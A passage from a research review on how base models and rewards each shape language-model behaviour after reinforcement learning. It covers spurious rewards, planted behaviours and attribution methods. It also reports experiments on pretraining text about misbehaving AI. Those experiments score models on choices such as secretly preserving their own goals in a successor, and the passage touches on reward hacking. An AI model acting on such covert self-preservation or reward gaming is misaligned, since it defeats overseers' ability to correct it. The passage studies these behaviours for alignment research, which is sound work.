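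Christian and colleagues did not train language models on their reward models, so the size of the effect on finished assistants is unknown. Researchers could measure it by varying the language model's base and the reward model's base separately. Murthy and colleagues used a Llama-based reward model for both Qwen and Llama, so their experiment can't separate the effects of the two bases.

### The model family or the match with the task?

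As an earlier section described, Qwen models often improved under spurious rewards, while Llama models rarely did. Wu, Wang and colleagues propose that the match between model and task matters more than the model family. On their account, weak or wrong rewards help when the base model already has a high pass@k on the task.

The researchers tested this on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using mathematics and logic problems. Both models had a high pass@k on two parts of KOR-Bench, a test that uses unfamiliar rules so that memorised knowledge is of little use. In the Operation part, models apply newly defined mathematical operations, and the Counterfactual part describes imaginary situations. The researchers trained the models on mathematics problems for the mathematics tests and on separate logic puzzles from SynLogic for the other tests.

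| Model and test | Before training | Correct rewards | Random rewards | Rewards for wrong answers | Format-only rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, MATH-500 | 40.8% | 71.0% | 57.5% | 57.0% | 55.3% |
| Llama, MATH-500 | 32.5% | 38.6% | 26.8% | 26.4% | 31.5% |
| Qwen, Operation | 27.2% | 82.4% | 53.6% | 60.8% | 37.2% |
| Llama, Operation | 60.4% | 76.0% | 69.2% | 70.0% | 68.8% |
| Qwen, Counterfactual | 17.2% | 79.6% | 30.8% | 12.8% | 21.6% |
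| Llama, Counterfactual | 86.4% | 88.8% | 87.2% | 83.2% | 85.6% |
| Qwen, SynLogic | 1.5% | 42.6% | 10.2% | 0.0% | 1.5% |
| Llama, SynLogic | 0.8% | 21.0% | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.8% |

The most important results are Llama's on Operation. All three spurious rewards raised its accuracy by 8 to 10 points, so the effect is not unique to Qwen. The gains probably didn't come from memorised questions, because neither model could complete a single Operation problem from its opening words. They also didn't depend on writing code, because Llama wrote none on these problems before training or after training with spurious rewards. Contamination or code may still explain Qwen's gains in mathematics, but they can't explain every gain from a spurious reward.

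The proposed rule fits the rest of the table less well. Llama had a high pass@k on Counterfactual but gained almost nothing there from spurious rewards, perhaps because it already answered 86% of the questions correctly. Rewards for wrong answers made Qwen slightly worse on the same test. Qwen's accuracy on SynLogic rose by almost 9 points under random rewards even though its pass@k there was low.

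A better predictor might be the difference between pass@k and accuracy on the first attempt. Training could make correct answers more common in a model with a high pass@k and a low first-attempt score, whereas a model that is nearly always right has little left to gain. That would explain Llama's results on Counterfactual, but not why Qwen improved on SynLogic.

Removing part of the reward produced a similar pattern. Wu, Wang and colleagues trained Qwen only on its incorrect answers, which discouraged mistakes but did not reinforce successes. It reached 68.7% on MATH-500, compared with 71.0% from full training. On SynLogic, training only on incorrect answers left accuracy at 1.5%, while training only on correct answers raised it to 24.8%. Discouraging mistakes may be enough when the model's other answers are mostly good, but a model that rarely succeeds needs its correct answers reinforced.

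Pass@k also seems useful for predicting the results of ordinary reinforcement learning. *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (2026) describes research in which pass@k at large k was a better predictor of a model's performance after reinforcement learning than its score after supervised fine-tuning. That supports measuring pass@k before comparing models, but it does not establish a threshold above which spurious rewards will work.

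Results for Qwen itself also conflict. Random rewards raised Qwen2.5-7B's MATH-500 score by 16.7 points in this study, but Shao and colleagues found no clear benefit for the general-purpose Qwen2.5 models. The two groups used different algorithms and settings, and results from random rewards can vary widely between runs. Even the narrow claim that random rewards help Qwen2.5-7B at mathematics is therefore uncertain.

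### How much can two or three families establish?

Base models from different companies differ in many ways. OLMo-7B and T5-11B differ in size, architecture and pretraining data, so the cross-tuning results show that the base model has an effect, but not which of these differences caused it. Wu, Wang and colleagues compared a pretrained Qwen model with an instruction-tuned Llama model, so some of the difference they found may come from instruction tuning, which other evidence suggests can change a model's stances within a few hundred steps.

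Tokenisers, which divide text into tokens, also vary between models. A word that is a single token in one model may be two in another, which affects comparisons of token probabilities. Christian and colleagues therefore used only nouns that were single tokens in both models, which excluded many words.

Prompt templates can also favour one model family. *Select and Improve* (2026) cites evidence that pretrained Qwen2.5 models reason well without any structured prompt, which suggests that their pretraining data had already prepared them for such questions. Giving every model the same template may therefore be unfair, so each model needs the template checks described in the previous section.

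Models from different companies can share tendencies because their pretraining data overlaps. Suppose three model families all begin to flatter users when trained with the same reward. The reward may have created the flattery, or it may have strengthened a tendency the models already shared, since all three probably learned from much of the same web text. Agreement between families is stronger evidence that the reward caused the behaviour if the base models behaved differently before that training.

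A comparison also proves less when it includes fewer model families. Suppose a researcher believes that heavy training on mathematics makes models respond to spurious rewards, tests two families, and finds that only the one with heavy mathematics training responds. If exactly one of the two was going to respond for some unrelated reason, the result would still match the theory half the time. With six families, three of them heavily trained on mathematics, a perfect match would occur by chance only once in 20 if exactly three were going to respond. Running more seeds improves the estimate for each model but doesn't make a chance match between families less likely.

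Comparing many checkpoints within one family removes some of these differences, but successive checkpoints still differ in how much data they have seen and what kind. To isolate one feature, researchers can start from a single model and change only that feature before training, as Clay and colleagues did when they made a target behaviour more or less likely.

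## What happens when the base model is altered on purpose and the reward kept fixed?

Copying one model and changing a single feature in the copy avoids the main weakness of comparing models such as OLMo-7B and T5-11B, which differ in many ways at once. If both versions then get the same training, the effect of the change is

M(*b*₁, *r*) − M(*b*₀, *r*)

where *b*₀ is the original model, *b*₁ is the altered copy and *r* is the reward they share. If the two runs end differently, and repeated runs rule out chance, the altered feature is the cause. The design also gives a definite meaning to "another base model", which is otherwise vague.

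It is hard to change only one feature of a base model. Training it on one sentence also trains it on the style of that sentence, and may shift its answers to other prompts. Comparing it with a copy trained for the same amount on unrelated text helps to separate these effects.

Altering a base model costs more the earlier in training the change is made. Fine-tuning a small model takes a few graphics processors, but changing what a model learned in pretraining means pretraining it again. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) put the cost at about 20,000 processor-hours, or $35,000, for each model of 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Because of this cost, they trained each version only once, so they couldn't measure how much two runs of the same version would differ.

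### Making one sentence more or less likely

Clay and colleagues chose an easily counted behaviour, writing the line from *Forrest Gump* that compares life to a box of chocolates. They made two altered copies of each of four Qwen models. They trained one copy to produce film quotes, and made the target line 20% of the examples so that the copy would be more likely to write it. On the other copy, they ran fine-tuning in reverse, increasing the model's prediction error on the line until it almost never appeared.

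All three versions then went through the same reinforcement learning. The reward was 0 for an output without the line and between 0.5 and 1 for an output with it, depending on how much extra text surrounded the line. The table shows how often each version wrote the line in 10,000 samples, before and after training.

| Model | Line made likelier | Unmodified | Line suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 42.8% → 100.0% | 0.00% → 0.00% | 0.00% → 0.00% |
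| Qwen2-7B | 28.75% → 99.6% | 3.52% → 99.9% | 0.00% → 0.00% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 14.04% → 98.7% | 0.48% → 10.0% | 0.00% → 0.00% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 7.96% → 92.5% | 0.31% → 0.71% | 0.00% → 0.00% |

The fairest comparisons are within a row, because all three versions share an architecture and a pretraining run. The reward barely affected the unmodified Qwen2-1.5B but made the line almost certain in the copy that started at 8%. Comparing rows is riskier, though it does show that size was not decisive. The largest model never wrote the line without help, while Qwen2-7B learned it from a natural rate of 3.5%. (The paper's text describes the unmodified Qwen3-1.7B as failing entirely, but its table gives 10.0%.)

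These results don't fit the formula in the first section, in which a reward adds the same amount to the log-odds whatever the starting rate. In Qwen2-1.5B, training raised the log-odds by 5.0 nats in the copy that started at 8% and by only 0.8 in the unmodified version. If the unmodified version had also gained 5.0 nats, it would have ended at about 31%.

The shortfall is probably due to sampling. In groups of 16 outputs, the copy that started at 8% would at first produce the line in 73% of groups, and the unmodified version in 5%. Qwen2-7B, which started at 3.5%, made little progress for about 40 steps and then improved rapidly. Some of the runs that failed might therefore have succeeded with more training, so the table shows only what this amount of training can do.

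The experiment doesn't fully isolate the starting rate. The first copy had also practised answering with film quotes in general, which might have made the target easier to learn. A copy fine-tuned only on the *other* quotes would test this, but the experiment didn't include one.

### When the reward contains the steps of the solution

Clay and colleagues repeated the experiment with the AIME problem from the first section. The problem is to count the pairs of whole numbers between −100 and 100 that satisfy 12*x*² − *xy* − 6*y*² = 0. The left side factors into (3*x* + 2*y*)(4*x* − 3*y*). The first factor is zero for 67 pairs and the second for 51, but both counts include (0, 0), so the answer is 117.

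The sparse reward was 1 for an answer of 117 and 0 for anything else. For the dense reward, a language model with 32 billion parameters read each response and looked for five milestones:

| Milestone | Reward |
|---|---|
| Sets up a correct approach, such as factoring | 0.05 |
| Finds the correct relations between *x* and *y* | 0.05 |
| Applies the limits of −100 and 100 correctly | 0.10 |
| Counts the solutions correctly for at least one factor | 0.15 |
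| Subtracts the pair that both counts include | 0.25 |

A final answer of 117 scored 1, regardless of which milestones the response reached. An answer of 118, which comes from forgetting to subtract the shared pair, scored 0.6. Responses lost points for repeating themselves or for not putting the answer in a box.

As the first section reported, the unmodified model rose from 3.9% to 10.2% under the sparse reward and to 92.2% under the dense one. With 128 samples, the smaller rise is barely distinguishable from chance. The copy that had already practised the solution started at 26.6% and reached about 86% under both rewards.

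Clay and colleagues conclude that a sufficiently detailed reward can teach behaviours that the base model almost never produces, and that failures to teach them come from sparse rewards. Their data support only part of this, because the unmodified model already solved the problem in 3.9% of attempts. At that rate, it had about a 92% chance of solving the problem at least once in 64 attempts, so by the usual pass@k standard it could already do it.

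The film quote gives a better test, because some of those models started with no successes at all. There, the dense reward was the similarity between the output and the line:

1 − (edit distance)/(length of the longer text)

The edit distance is the number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into the other. This dense reward brought the unmodified Qwen3-1.7B to 48.8%, compared with 10.0% under the sparse reward, and Qwen2-1.5B to 7.0%, compared with 0.71%. But the unmodified Qwen3-8B stayed at zero, as did all four suppressed copies. The dense reward helped models that rarely produced the behaviour, but not those that had never produced it in 10,000 samples. A better-designed reward might have succeeded. Under this one, a wrong letter in the 68-character line lowers the score by only about 1.5%, so a model gains little by getting the line exactly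 right.

The AIME reward has a different weakness as evidence, because whoever wrote the milestones had already solved the problem. The last milestone covers the trap that leads to 118 instead of 117. In effect, the reward guided the model through the solution step by step, and nobody could write such a reward for a problem they could not solve. Clay and colleagues observed that the successful responses combined steps in ways that differed from the solution they had used for fine-tuning, which suggests that the model did more than copy one text. To find out whether it learned a method or only how to reach 117, they could change the coefficients in the equation and test the model again without further training.

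The suppressed copy never answered 117, but its average score under the dense reward rose to about 0.6, which Clay and colleagues see as a sign that it had relearned the intermediate steps. However, a response earns exactly 0.6 for all five milestones without the right answer, and also for answering 118. The model may have recovered the reasoning, or it may have settled on the wrong answer with the highest reward.

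### Changing what a model reads about AI

A behaviour planted just before reinforcement learning has had no time to become part of the model's wider knowledge. Tice and colleagues instead changed the pretraining text, to test whether stories and articles about misbehaving AI make a model more likely to misbehave. They trained each model on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens in a mid-training stage. They left the text unfiltered for one version and removed most discussion of AI for another. For two more, about 1% of the tokens came from synthetic documents in which an AI faces a high-stakes choice. The AI behaves well in one version's documents and badly in the other's.

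The researchers then post-trained every model the same way, with supervised fine-tuning followed by DPO on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. They did not use a reward to score the models' own outputs, so the results are evidence about whether the effects of pretraining survive imitation and preference learning. Reinforcement learning might have changed the models more.

Each test scenario offers two actions, one of them misaligned, such as secretly preserving the model's own goals in its successor. The table shows how often models chose the misaligned action. It includes versions given the synthetic documents only near the end of base-model training. The prompt for post-trained models described each one as a helpful, honest and harmless assistant.

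| Text about AI | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered web text | 44.7% | 33.5% |
| Most AI discussion removed | 30.9% | 27.7% |
| Well-behaved AI added throughout | 9.2% | 9.3% |
| Well-behaved AI added in the last billion tokens | 0.9% | 9.4% |
| Misbehaving AI added throughout | 50.8% | 20.9% |
| Misbehaving AI added in mid-training only | 67.2% | 42.3% |
| Misbehaving AI added in the last billion tokens | 73.5% | 42.6% |

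Training on documents about well-behaved AI had a large effect that persisted through post-training. The model trained on them also differed from the unfiltered model on a separate set of questions for which the researchers had written no documents. After post-training, the rates on those questions were 7.1% for the model trained on the documents and 31.3% for the unfiltered model. The documents still closely resembled the test, and Tice and colleagues suggest that this similarity may be the main reason they worked. Fictional stories about kind AI companions had a much smaller effect.

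The model trained on documents about misbehaving AI throughout pretraining was slightly more misaligned than the unfiltered model before post-training but, surprisingly, clearly less misaligned afterwards, at 20.9% against 33.5%. The same reversal appeared with three other system prompts. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to remove in post-training, as earlier research on toxic text had found. A model trained on similar documents only near the end of pretraining finished more misaligned than the unfiltered one.

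The difference may be due to timing or to quantity, because the model that read these documents throughout saw about ten times as many of them. It may also be due to chance, because the paper's error bars cover variation between prompt wordings but not between repeated training runs. It is puzzling that the model exposed throughout became much less misaligned early in mid-training, while it was still reading the same proportion of bad examples.

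The unfiltered model's 44.7% is also less alarming than it seems, because it may partly reflect a failure to tell the options apart. The researchers presented every question with its options in both orders, so a model that always chose the first option would score exactly 50%, and the unfiltered model had the strongest bias towards one position. Scores far from 50%, such as 9% or 73%, are much better evidence of a real tendency.

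Rates before post-training did not predict rates afterwards, which matters for attribution. The unfiltered model and the model exposed throughout to misbehaving AI switched order after post-training. The two models trained on text about well-behaved AI differed tenfold before post-training but had equal rates afterwards.

### Models that behave alike until training continues

Two base models can pass the same tests and still respond differently to later training. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) made six copies of an OLMo 2 model with one billion parameters, which had so far been trained on 49 billion tokens. They trained each copy on another 500 million tokens, about 1% of the total, from a single source. The sources included ordinary web text, mathematics, discussions of how AI should behave, and safety text, which contained harmful requests, unsafe draft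 replies and critiques of those drafts.

Every copy then went through the same supervised fine-tuning, which taught it to refuse harmful requests. Afterwards, the copy trained on web text refused 89.5% of harmful requests and the copy trained on safety text refused 88.2%. The two also scored similarly on instruction following and general knowledge.

The researchers then continued training in three ways, none meant to change refusals. One was DPO on preferences for helpful answers. The other two used GRPO with a reward for correct arithmetic. In one the model had to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers, and in the other, called Countdown, it had to combine given numbers to reach a target.

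| Later training | Final accuracy on the new task (web, safety) | Refusal lost, web copy | Refusal lost, safety copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on preferences | Not applicable | 32.2 points | 24.0 points |
| GRPO, common divisors | 59.4%, 58.7% | 16.9 points | 6.1 points |
| GRPO, Countdown | 40.0%, 39.8% | 18.2 points | 10.5 points |

Both copies learned the arithmetic equally well, but the web copy lost more of its refusals. The reward did not score refusals, but training on it still reduced them, by an amount that depended on the base model. A researcher who studied only the web copy would conclude that arithmetic training badly damages refusals, and would miss that the damage is much smaller in the safety copy.

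The copies trained on mathematics and on discussions of AI behaviour gained no consistent protection under DPO. The AI discussions contained more explicit refusals than the safety text did, so copying phrases such as "I cannot" probably does not explain the safety copy's protection. The parameters of the web and safety copies moved by almost the same amount during DPO, so the safety copy did not simply resist all change.

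The safety copy kept a general tendency to refuse. It also refused more of the harmless requests that sounded dangerous than the other copy did, and a separate classifier measured at most a weak difference in harmfulness between the two copies' outputs.

Lu and colleagues conclude that behaviour after fine-tuning can hide an imprint from pretraining. But they generated answers with greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token and so hides differences in confidence. Suppose one model refuses a request with probability 0.55 and another with probability 0.95, and the first token determines whether the model refuses. Under greedy decoding, both models refuse. If later training lowers the log-odds of refusal by 1 nat in both models, the probabilities fall to 0.31 and 0.87, and under greedy decoding only the first model stops refusing. The imprint may therefore have been visible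 in the refusal probabilities before the later training. Sampling many replies at that stage, or measuring log-probabilities as in the perplexity studies, would show whether it was.

The effect also shrank in models with longer pretraining. When the researchers gave the same 500 million tokens to a model already trained on 504 billion, the safety text preserved only 3.0 points of refusal under DPO, less than the variation between runs. In a model trained on four trillion, it preserved about 0.5. The pattern did appear in Pythia, another family of small models, where DPO removed 25.3 points of refusal from the web copy and 10.5 from the safety copy. The researchers repeated the main experiments with three random seeds, but varied the seed only from fine-tuning onward, not in the pretraining on the 500 million tokens.

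### Pretraining and the spread of a new habit

The base model may also affect how far a newly learned behaviour spreads. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, using an artificial language where they could control everything the model had read. Each prompt described a sequence of steps, and each task had two valid kinds of answer. In one task, for example, the model could give either the last step or the first step. The researchers arbitrarily called one kind of answer aligned (the last step, in this task) and the other misaligned.

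One study pretrained four copies of GPT-2 small, a very small language model, with misaligned answers making up between 32.5% and 100% of the pretraining examples. It then fine-tuned every copy to give aligned answers everywhere. Finally, it fine-tuned each copy for eight steps on misaligned answers to one task in one domain and counted misaligned answers everywhere else. All the training was supervised learning, without a reward.

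On the easiest task, pretraining made little difference. The model gave misaligned answers 15% to 18% of the time outside the combination that the researchers had trained it on. On the hardest task, that rate rose from about 7% to 15% as the share of misaligned pretraining examples increased. It also rose from 20% to 37% of the rate within the trained combination. Greater exposure to misaligned examples in pretraining may therefore let a narrow change spread more widely, at least for skills that the model has not learned well.

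Some of the misaligned answers may predate the final step. In the same artificial world, one model still gave misaligned answers 22% of the time on the easiest task after its alignment stage, and the measure of spread does not appear to subtract these. If copies with more misaligned pretraining kept more of these answers, the increase would partly reflect incomplete alignment. The experiment covered only two tasks and four pretraining mixtures, so its result is a reason to run it with real language, which Askin and colleagues say would be extremely expensive.

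### Is a planted behaviour a fair substitute for a natural one?

Whether a planted behaviour is a good substitute for a natural one depends on the question. It is a good substitute if a researcher wants to know whether a reward can reinforce a behaviour that appears in 1% of rollouts, because the reward acts on the rollouts regardless of how the model came to produce them. The film-quote results fit this view, since the reward reinforced the line both in Qwen2-7B, which produced it naturally, and in smaller models that had learned it through fine-tuning.

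Planted behaviours are a worse guide to how long a natural tendency lasts, because they are usually the last thing the model learned. Lu and colleagues tested the effect of order by training two copies of a model on the same safety text and web text in opposite orders. On XSTest, a set of unsafe requests, DPO removed 34.8 points of refusal when the safety text came last and 50.7 when it came first. Timing also mattered in Tice and colleagues' experiments, where documents about misbehaving AI raised misalignment after post-training if added late but lowered it if added throughout. Testing only late addition, which takes less compute, would have given the wrong direction for the effect. For documents about well-behaved AI, adding them late gave almost the same final result as adding them throughout, so the late version is sometimes enough.

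They are also a poor guide to how widely a tendency spreads. A film quote is one string of words, whereas a tendency to flatter can appear in thousands of phrasings and may be linked in pretraining text to other traits, such as dishonesty. Jose and Stastny's explanation for reward hacking relies on such links between cheating and other bad behaviour. Fine-tuning on a narrow set of examples may produce a behaviour at the right rate without producing these links.

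Another difficulty with suppression is that a model that has learned to avoid an answer is different from one that never knew it. On the AIME problem, the suppressed copy could earn every point short of the correct answer, yet it never wrote 117. That looks more like a block on one output than ignorance of the mathematics. Filtering the relevant text out of pretraining would be a better way to create a model that lacks the behaviour, but it is far more expensive.

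No study described here directly compares a planted behaviour with a natural one in otherwise identical models. Researchers could do this by removing a topic from one model's pretraining data, fine-tuning that model until the behaviour is as likely on each prompt as it is in an unfiltered model, and then giving both models the same reinforcement learning. If both respond alike, planting that behaviour is a fair substitute for learning it in pretraining. Matching average rates would not be enough, since Lu and colleagues' copies had similar rates and still diverged.

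### Checking other tests against a known answer

Even an imperfect planted habit is useful, because the researcher knows where it came from. Suppose she alters a base model so that it ends 30% of its answers with a proverb, then trains it on mathematics with a reward that ignores endings. The habit comes from the base model, since it was there before training, would survive any other reward that ignores it, and would not appear in a copy without the alteration. In a second model, she plants the same habit at a rate of 1% and gives extra reward for proverbs. The habit then becomes common only because of the reward, although it still had to be planted first.

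She can then give the finished models and their base models to colleagues who don't know which is which, and ask them to trace the habit using perplexity, pass@k or a change of reward. If a test gives the same result for both models, it cannot tell these two cases apart. The set should also include a model fine-tuned on the same amount of unrelated text, to measure how often each test detects a planted habit when there is none. She should also check that solutions ending in proverbs are not correct more often than others, because the mathematics reward would then indirectly favour proverbs.

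Existing experiments already allow some checks of this kind. If the *Forrest Gump* line takes about 16 tokens, its perplexity is roughly 1.43 under the unmodified Qwen2-1.5B and 1.17 under the altered copy, which had practised the line. Both values are low enough that someone using the perplexity test would probably conclude that both models already had the behaviour. Yet training with the same reward brought the unmodified model to 0.71% and the altered copy to 92.5%. Pass@256 does somewhat better, since it ranks the two models correctly, at about 55% for the unmodified model and nearly 100% for the altered copy. But few people who saw a result of 55% would expect training to fail almost completely.

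The behaviour's rate before the later training is a worse guide to the other two known differences. The web and safety copies showed almost no difference on this measure before their refusal rates diverged, and it ranked two of the models that had read different text about AI in the wrong order. In both cases, giving the altered and unaltered models the same further training revealed the difference.

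A test that finds a planted proverb may still miss a subtler tendency, so researchers should try it on a range of planted behaviours. These should vary in strength, from appearing in half of all replies to one in a thousand, and in form, from a fixed sentence to a general attitude. Researchers should plant some through pretraining documents and others through fine-tuning. If a test finds only behaviours that are strong, word-for-word and introduced late in training, a negative result is weak evidence that a habit such as flattery did not come from web text used much earlier.

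## Can the two influences be expressed as percentages?

Shao and colleagues describe the 21.4-point gain from random rewards as nearly matching the 29.1-point gain from ground-truth rewards. They do not turn these gains into shares of influence, but a reader could easily do so. Dividing the smaller gain by the larger gives 74%, which would suggest that about three quarters of the improvement came from the base model and one quarter from the reward.

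### The ratio of two gains

Attributing 74% of the gain to the base model means crediting it with the whole gain under random rewards, although the prompts and the optimiser also affect those runs. It also means assuming that the model trained on correct rewards gained the same 21.4 points in the same way, and then another 7.7. But by step 150, code use had risen under random rewards and fallen under correct rewards, so the model trained on correct rewards had not simply made the same changes and then improved further.

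The ratio also varies widely between experiments, and even within one. The Qwen rows in this table use results from Shao and colleagues, and the OLMo 2 rows use the average gains on arithmetic word problems reported in *Probe with Participation Trophies*.

| Model and measurement | Gain, random rewards | Gain, correct rewards | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH-500, 300 steps | 21.4 | 29.1 | 74% |
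| Same test, 150 steps | 15.6 | 28.8 | 54% |
| Same test, 300 steps, counting from the untrained model's score with Latin placeholder text | 2.0 | 9.7 | 21% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, AIME 2024 | 10.2 | 15.3 | 67% |
| OLMo 2, 34 billion tokens into pretraining | 0.5 | 0.4 | 125% |
| OLMo 2, end of pretraining | 4.3 | 79.5 | 5% |
| OLMo 2, 5 billion tokens into mid-training | 26.8 | 85.9 | 31% |
| OLMo 2, 13 billion tokens into mid-training | −11.7 | 80.4 | −15% |

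Qwen's ratio would be lower on the 2025 AIME than on the 2024 test, because most of the gain from random rewards disappeared on the 2025 test. The 125% comes from a checkpoint that didn't improve with either reward, so it is one chance fluctuation divided by another. The −15% can't be a share because it is negative.

The ratio depends as much on the choice of control as on the test. For Qwen on MATH-500, it is 47% if a format-only reward replaces the random one, 83% with rewards for wrong answers, and 93% with majority-vote rewards. Majority voting needs no answer key, so at least 93% of that gain was possible without one. *Probe with Participation Trophies* shows formally that the gain from random rewards is a lower bound on what procedures that use no information about correctness can achieve, since training on random rewards is only one of them.

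Chance also makes these percentages uncertain. If we treat the three MATH-500 scores behind the 74% as independent, the limited number of questions alone gives the ratio a 95% interval of roughly 57% to 90%. Differences between runs can be much larger. At the OLMo 2 checkpoint five billion tokens into mid-training, four of the eight random-reward runs ended between 59.0% and 77.5%, which would give ratios of 53% to 75%. The other four must have averaged no more than about 17%, for a ratio of 4% at most, so the 31% in the table is not close to the ratio for either group.

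### The answer depends on which factor changes first

A better design crosses base models with rewards. Suppose a behaviour has these rates in two base models, one with a weak tendency towards it and one with a strong tendency:

| | Without the reward | With the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Weak tendency | 10% | 20% |
| Strong tendency | 30% | 80% |

The rate rises by 70 points from the top left to the bottom right. If the base model changes first, it accounts for 20 of those points (10% to 30%) and the reward for the other 50. If the reward changes first, it accounts for only 10 points and the base model for the other 60 (20% to 80%). The base model's share is therefore 29% or 86%, depending on the order, even though all four rates are known exactly.

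The cause is an interaction between the base model's tendency and the reward. The reward adds 50 points in the model with the strong tendency and 10 in the other. The extra 40 points appear only when the strong tendency and the reward are both present, so they count toward whichever factor changes second.

A common way to avoid choosing an order is to use the Shapley value, which averages each factor's contribution over all possible orders. Lloyd Shapley devised it for dividing a joint payoff among the players of a game. Here the base model gets (20 + 60)/2 = 40 points and the reward gets (10 + 50)/2 = 30, which add up to 70.

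But the Shapley value splits the interaction in half by convention. It credits the base model with 40 points, the average of 20 and 60, although replacing the base model would not change the rate by 40 points in any experiment in the table. A developer who plans to keep the reward and switch to the other base model needs to know that the rate will change by 60 points, while someone comparing the models before any training needs to know that they differ by 20 points.

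As a real example, the table gives the average accuracy of two OLMo 2 checkpoints in *Probe with Participation Trophies* after training on each kind of reward.

| | Random rewards | Correct rewards |
|---|---|---|
| End of pretraining | 6.8% | 82.0% |
| 5 billion tokens into mid-training | 40.3% | 99.4% |

Moving to the later checkpoint adds 33.5 points under random rewards but only 17.4 under correct ones. The checkpoint's share of the total 92.6-point difference is therefore 36% or 19%, with a Shapley average of 27%. The interaction is negative this time, at −16.1 points, because correct rewards had already brought the earlier checkpoint to 82.0%, leaving less room for improvement. These figures are also uncertain, since the 82.0% is an average of runs that ended anywhere from 61.5% to 90.5%.

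The base model's influence can also be split in two, with the same difficulty. A base model generates the responses that the reward scores, and it also determines how much those responses change it. In the experiment that exchanged responses between these two checkpoints, the later checkpoint's average gain was 3.9 points larger than the earlier one's when both learned from the earlier one's responses, and 10.8 points larger when both learned from the later one's. The 3.9-point figure depends on a single exceptional run.

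### Percentage points or log-odds?

Whether the two influences interact at all can depend on the scale. In log-odds, the four rates in the invented example are −2.20, −1.39, −0.85 and 1.39. The reward adds 0.81 nats in the weak model and 2.23 in the strong one, so the interaction is 1.42 nats. The interaction is therefore still present in log-odds, but it makes up 40% of the total change, compared with 57% in percentage points.

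Changing only the last rate gives different results:

| Strong tendency, with the reward | Interaction in percentage points | Interaction in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0 | −0.37 |
| 49% | 9 | 0 |
| 80% | 40 | 1.42 |

The two influences add up only in percentage points at 40% and only in log-odds at 49%.

In the OLMo 2 results, the interaction even changes sign between percentage points and log-odds. Correct rewards improved the later checkpoint by fewer percentage points than the earlier one, 59.1 against 75.2. In log-odds they improved it by more, about 5.5 nats against 4.1, because going from 40% to 99.4% eliminated nearly every error. Whether mid-training appears to have made correct rewards more or less useful therefore depends on the scale used.

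Some interactions remain whatever scale is used. For example, random rewards raised average accuracy at one mid-training checkpoint of OLMo 2 and lowered it at another. No rescaling that preserves the order of the accuracies can turn a rise and a fall into the same effect, so a reversal like this is stronger evidence of an interaction than a difference in the size of the effect.

The formula in the first section gives a reason to prefer log-odds. In the simple case where the reward adds the same number of nats to the log-odds whatever the base model, the two influences don't interact, and the order in which you count them doesn't matter. In actual training, the number often varies with the base model, as it did in the film-quote experiment.

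Even when the formula holds, the same trained model and reward give different percentages depending on which unrewarded model the base model is compared with. Suppose a reward adds 5 nats to a behaviour that the base model shows 1% of the time. Compared with an unrewarded model that shows it 0.01% of the time, the base model contributes 4.6 nats of a total of 9.6, or 48%. Compared with one that shows it 0.0001% of the time, it contributes 9.2 of 14.2, or 65%.

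### Shares of the variation between models

Researchers who train many models can estimate how much of the *variation* among them is associated with each factor. Analysis of variance does this by comparing the average for each base model and each reward with the overall average. If the four cells of the invented example contain equal numbers of models, the base model accounts for 55% of the variance, the reward for 31% and the interaction for 14%.

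Now suppose that nine in ten base models have the strong tendency, while half the models of each kind still get the reward and all four rates stay the same. The base model's share falls to 20% and the reward's rises to 75%, with the interaction at 5%. Most of the models now have the same kind of base, so differences between bases account for less of the variation.

The geneticist Richard Lewontin made this argument about heritability in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (1974). Heritability is the share of a trait's variation within a population that is associated with genetic differences. Lewontin argued that it describes a particular population in a particular range of environments, and does not measure how far genes cause the trait. He wrote that if two men build a wall by laying bricks, we can divide the credit by counting the bricks each has laid, but if one mixes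 the mortar and the other lays the bricks, it would be absurd to divide it by comparing the volumes of mortar and brick.

Variance shares can also miss a cause completely. If every base model in a sample agrees with false statements 30% of the time, differences between base models explain none of the variation in agreement after training, even though the habit may have come from pretraining in every case. Variance shares can also overstate a cause when the sampled models are unusually different. In the cross-tuning study of cognitive biases, for example, models grouped more by base than by dataset partly because of how much OLMo-7B differs from T5-11B, and how much Tulu-2 differs from Flan.

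Lewontin proposed studying what geneticists call the norm of reaction instead, which gives the outcome for each genotype in each environment. The equivalent here is a table of how often each base model shows the behaviour under each reward. Researchers can calculate variance shares from that table for any mixture of models and rewards, but they can't recover the table from the shares.

### Splitting the gain into three terms

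Gao (2026), in *A Pre-Registered Causal Partition of Self-Consistency Elicitation and Reward Design in RLVR*, proposes a different division. The target is the common practice of subtracting accuracy under random rewards from accuracy under true ones and calling the result the effect of reward design. Gao compares four versions of the same base model:

- *Frozen*, with no training and accuracy a_F
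- *Random*, trained on random rewards, with accuracy a_R
- *Spurious*, rewarded for matching the most common answer in the group, with accuracy a_S
- *True*, rewarded for verified correct answers, with accuracy a_T

The total gain then splits into three terms:

a_T − a_F = (a_R − a_F) + (a_S − a_R) + (a_T − a_S)

Gao calls the three terms the null effect, elicitation and reward design. The equation holds for any four numbers, because a_R and a_S cancel. The informative parts are the names and how the terms change from one base model to another.

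To study those changes, Gao built a simulator that applies GRPO to a table of probabilities instead of a language model, and varied the strength of the prior, which is roughly how often the starting model is right. The reward-design term was 139% of a_T − a_R at a prior strength of 0.20 and 5% at 0.80. (The abstract prints the first figure as 0.139, but the share must exceed 100% when the elicitation term is negative.) If the model's most common answer is usually wrong, rewarding that answer makes the model worse, so the true reward has to make up for that loss as well as produce the gain. Majority voting improves the model almost as much as an answer key would when the most common answer is usually right.

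That pattern is plausible, and it shows that what the subtraction captures can vary between models. But Gao's claim that the subtraction is biased is too strong. True minus random correctly estimates the effect of replacing a coin toss with an answer key. It is biased only as an estimate of the advantage of an answer key over majority voting.

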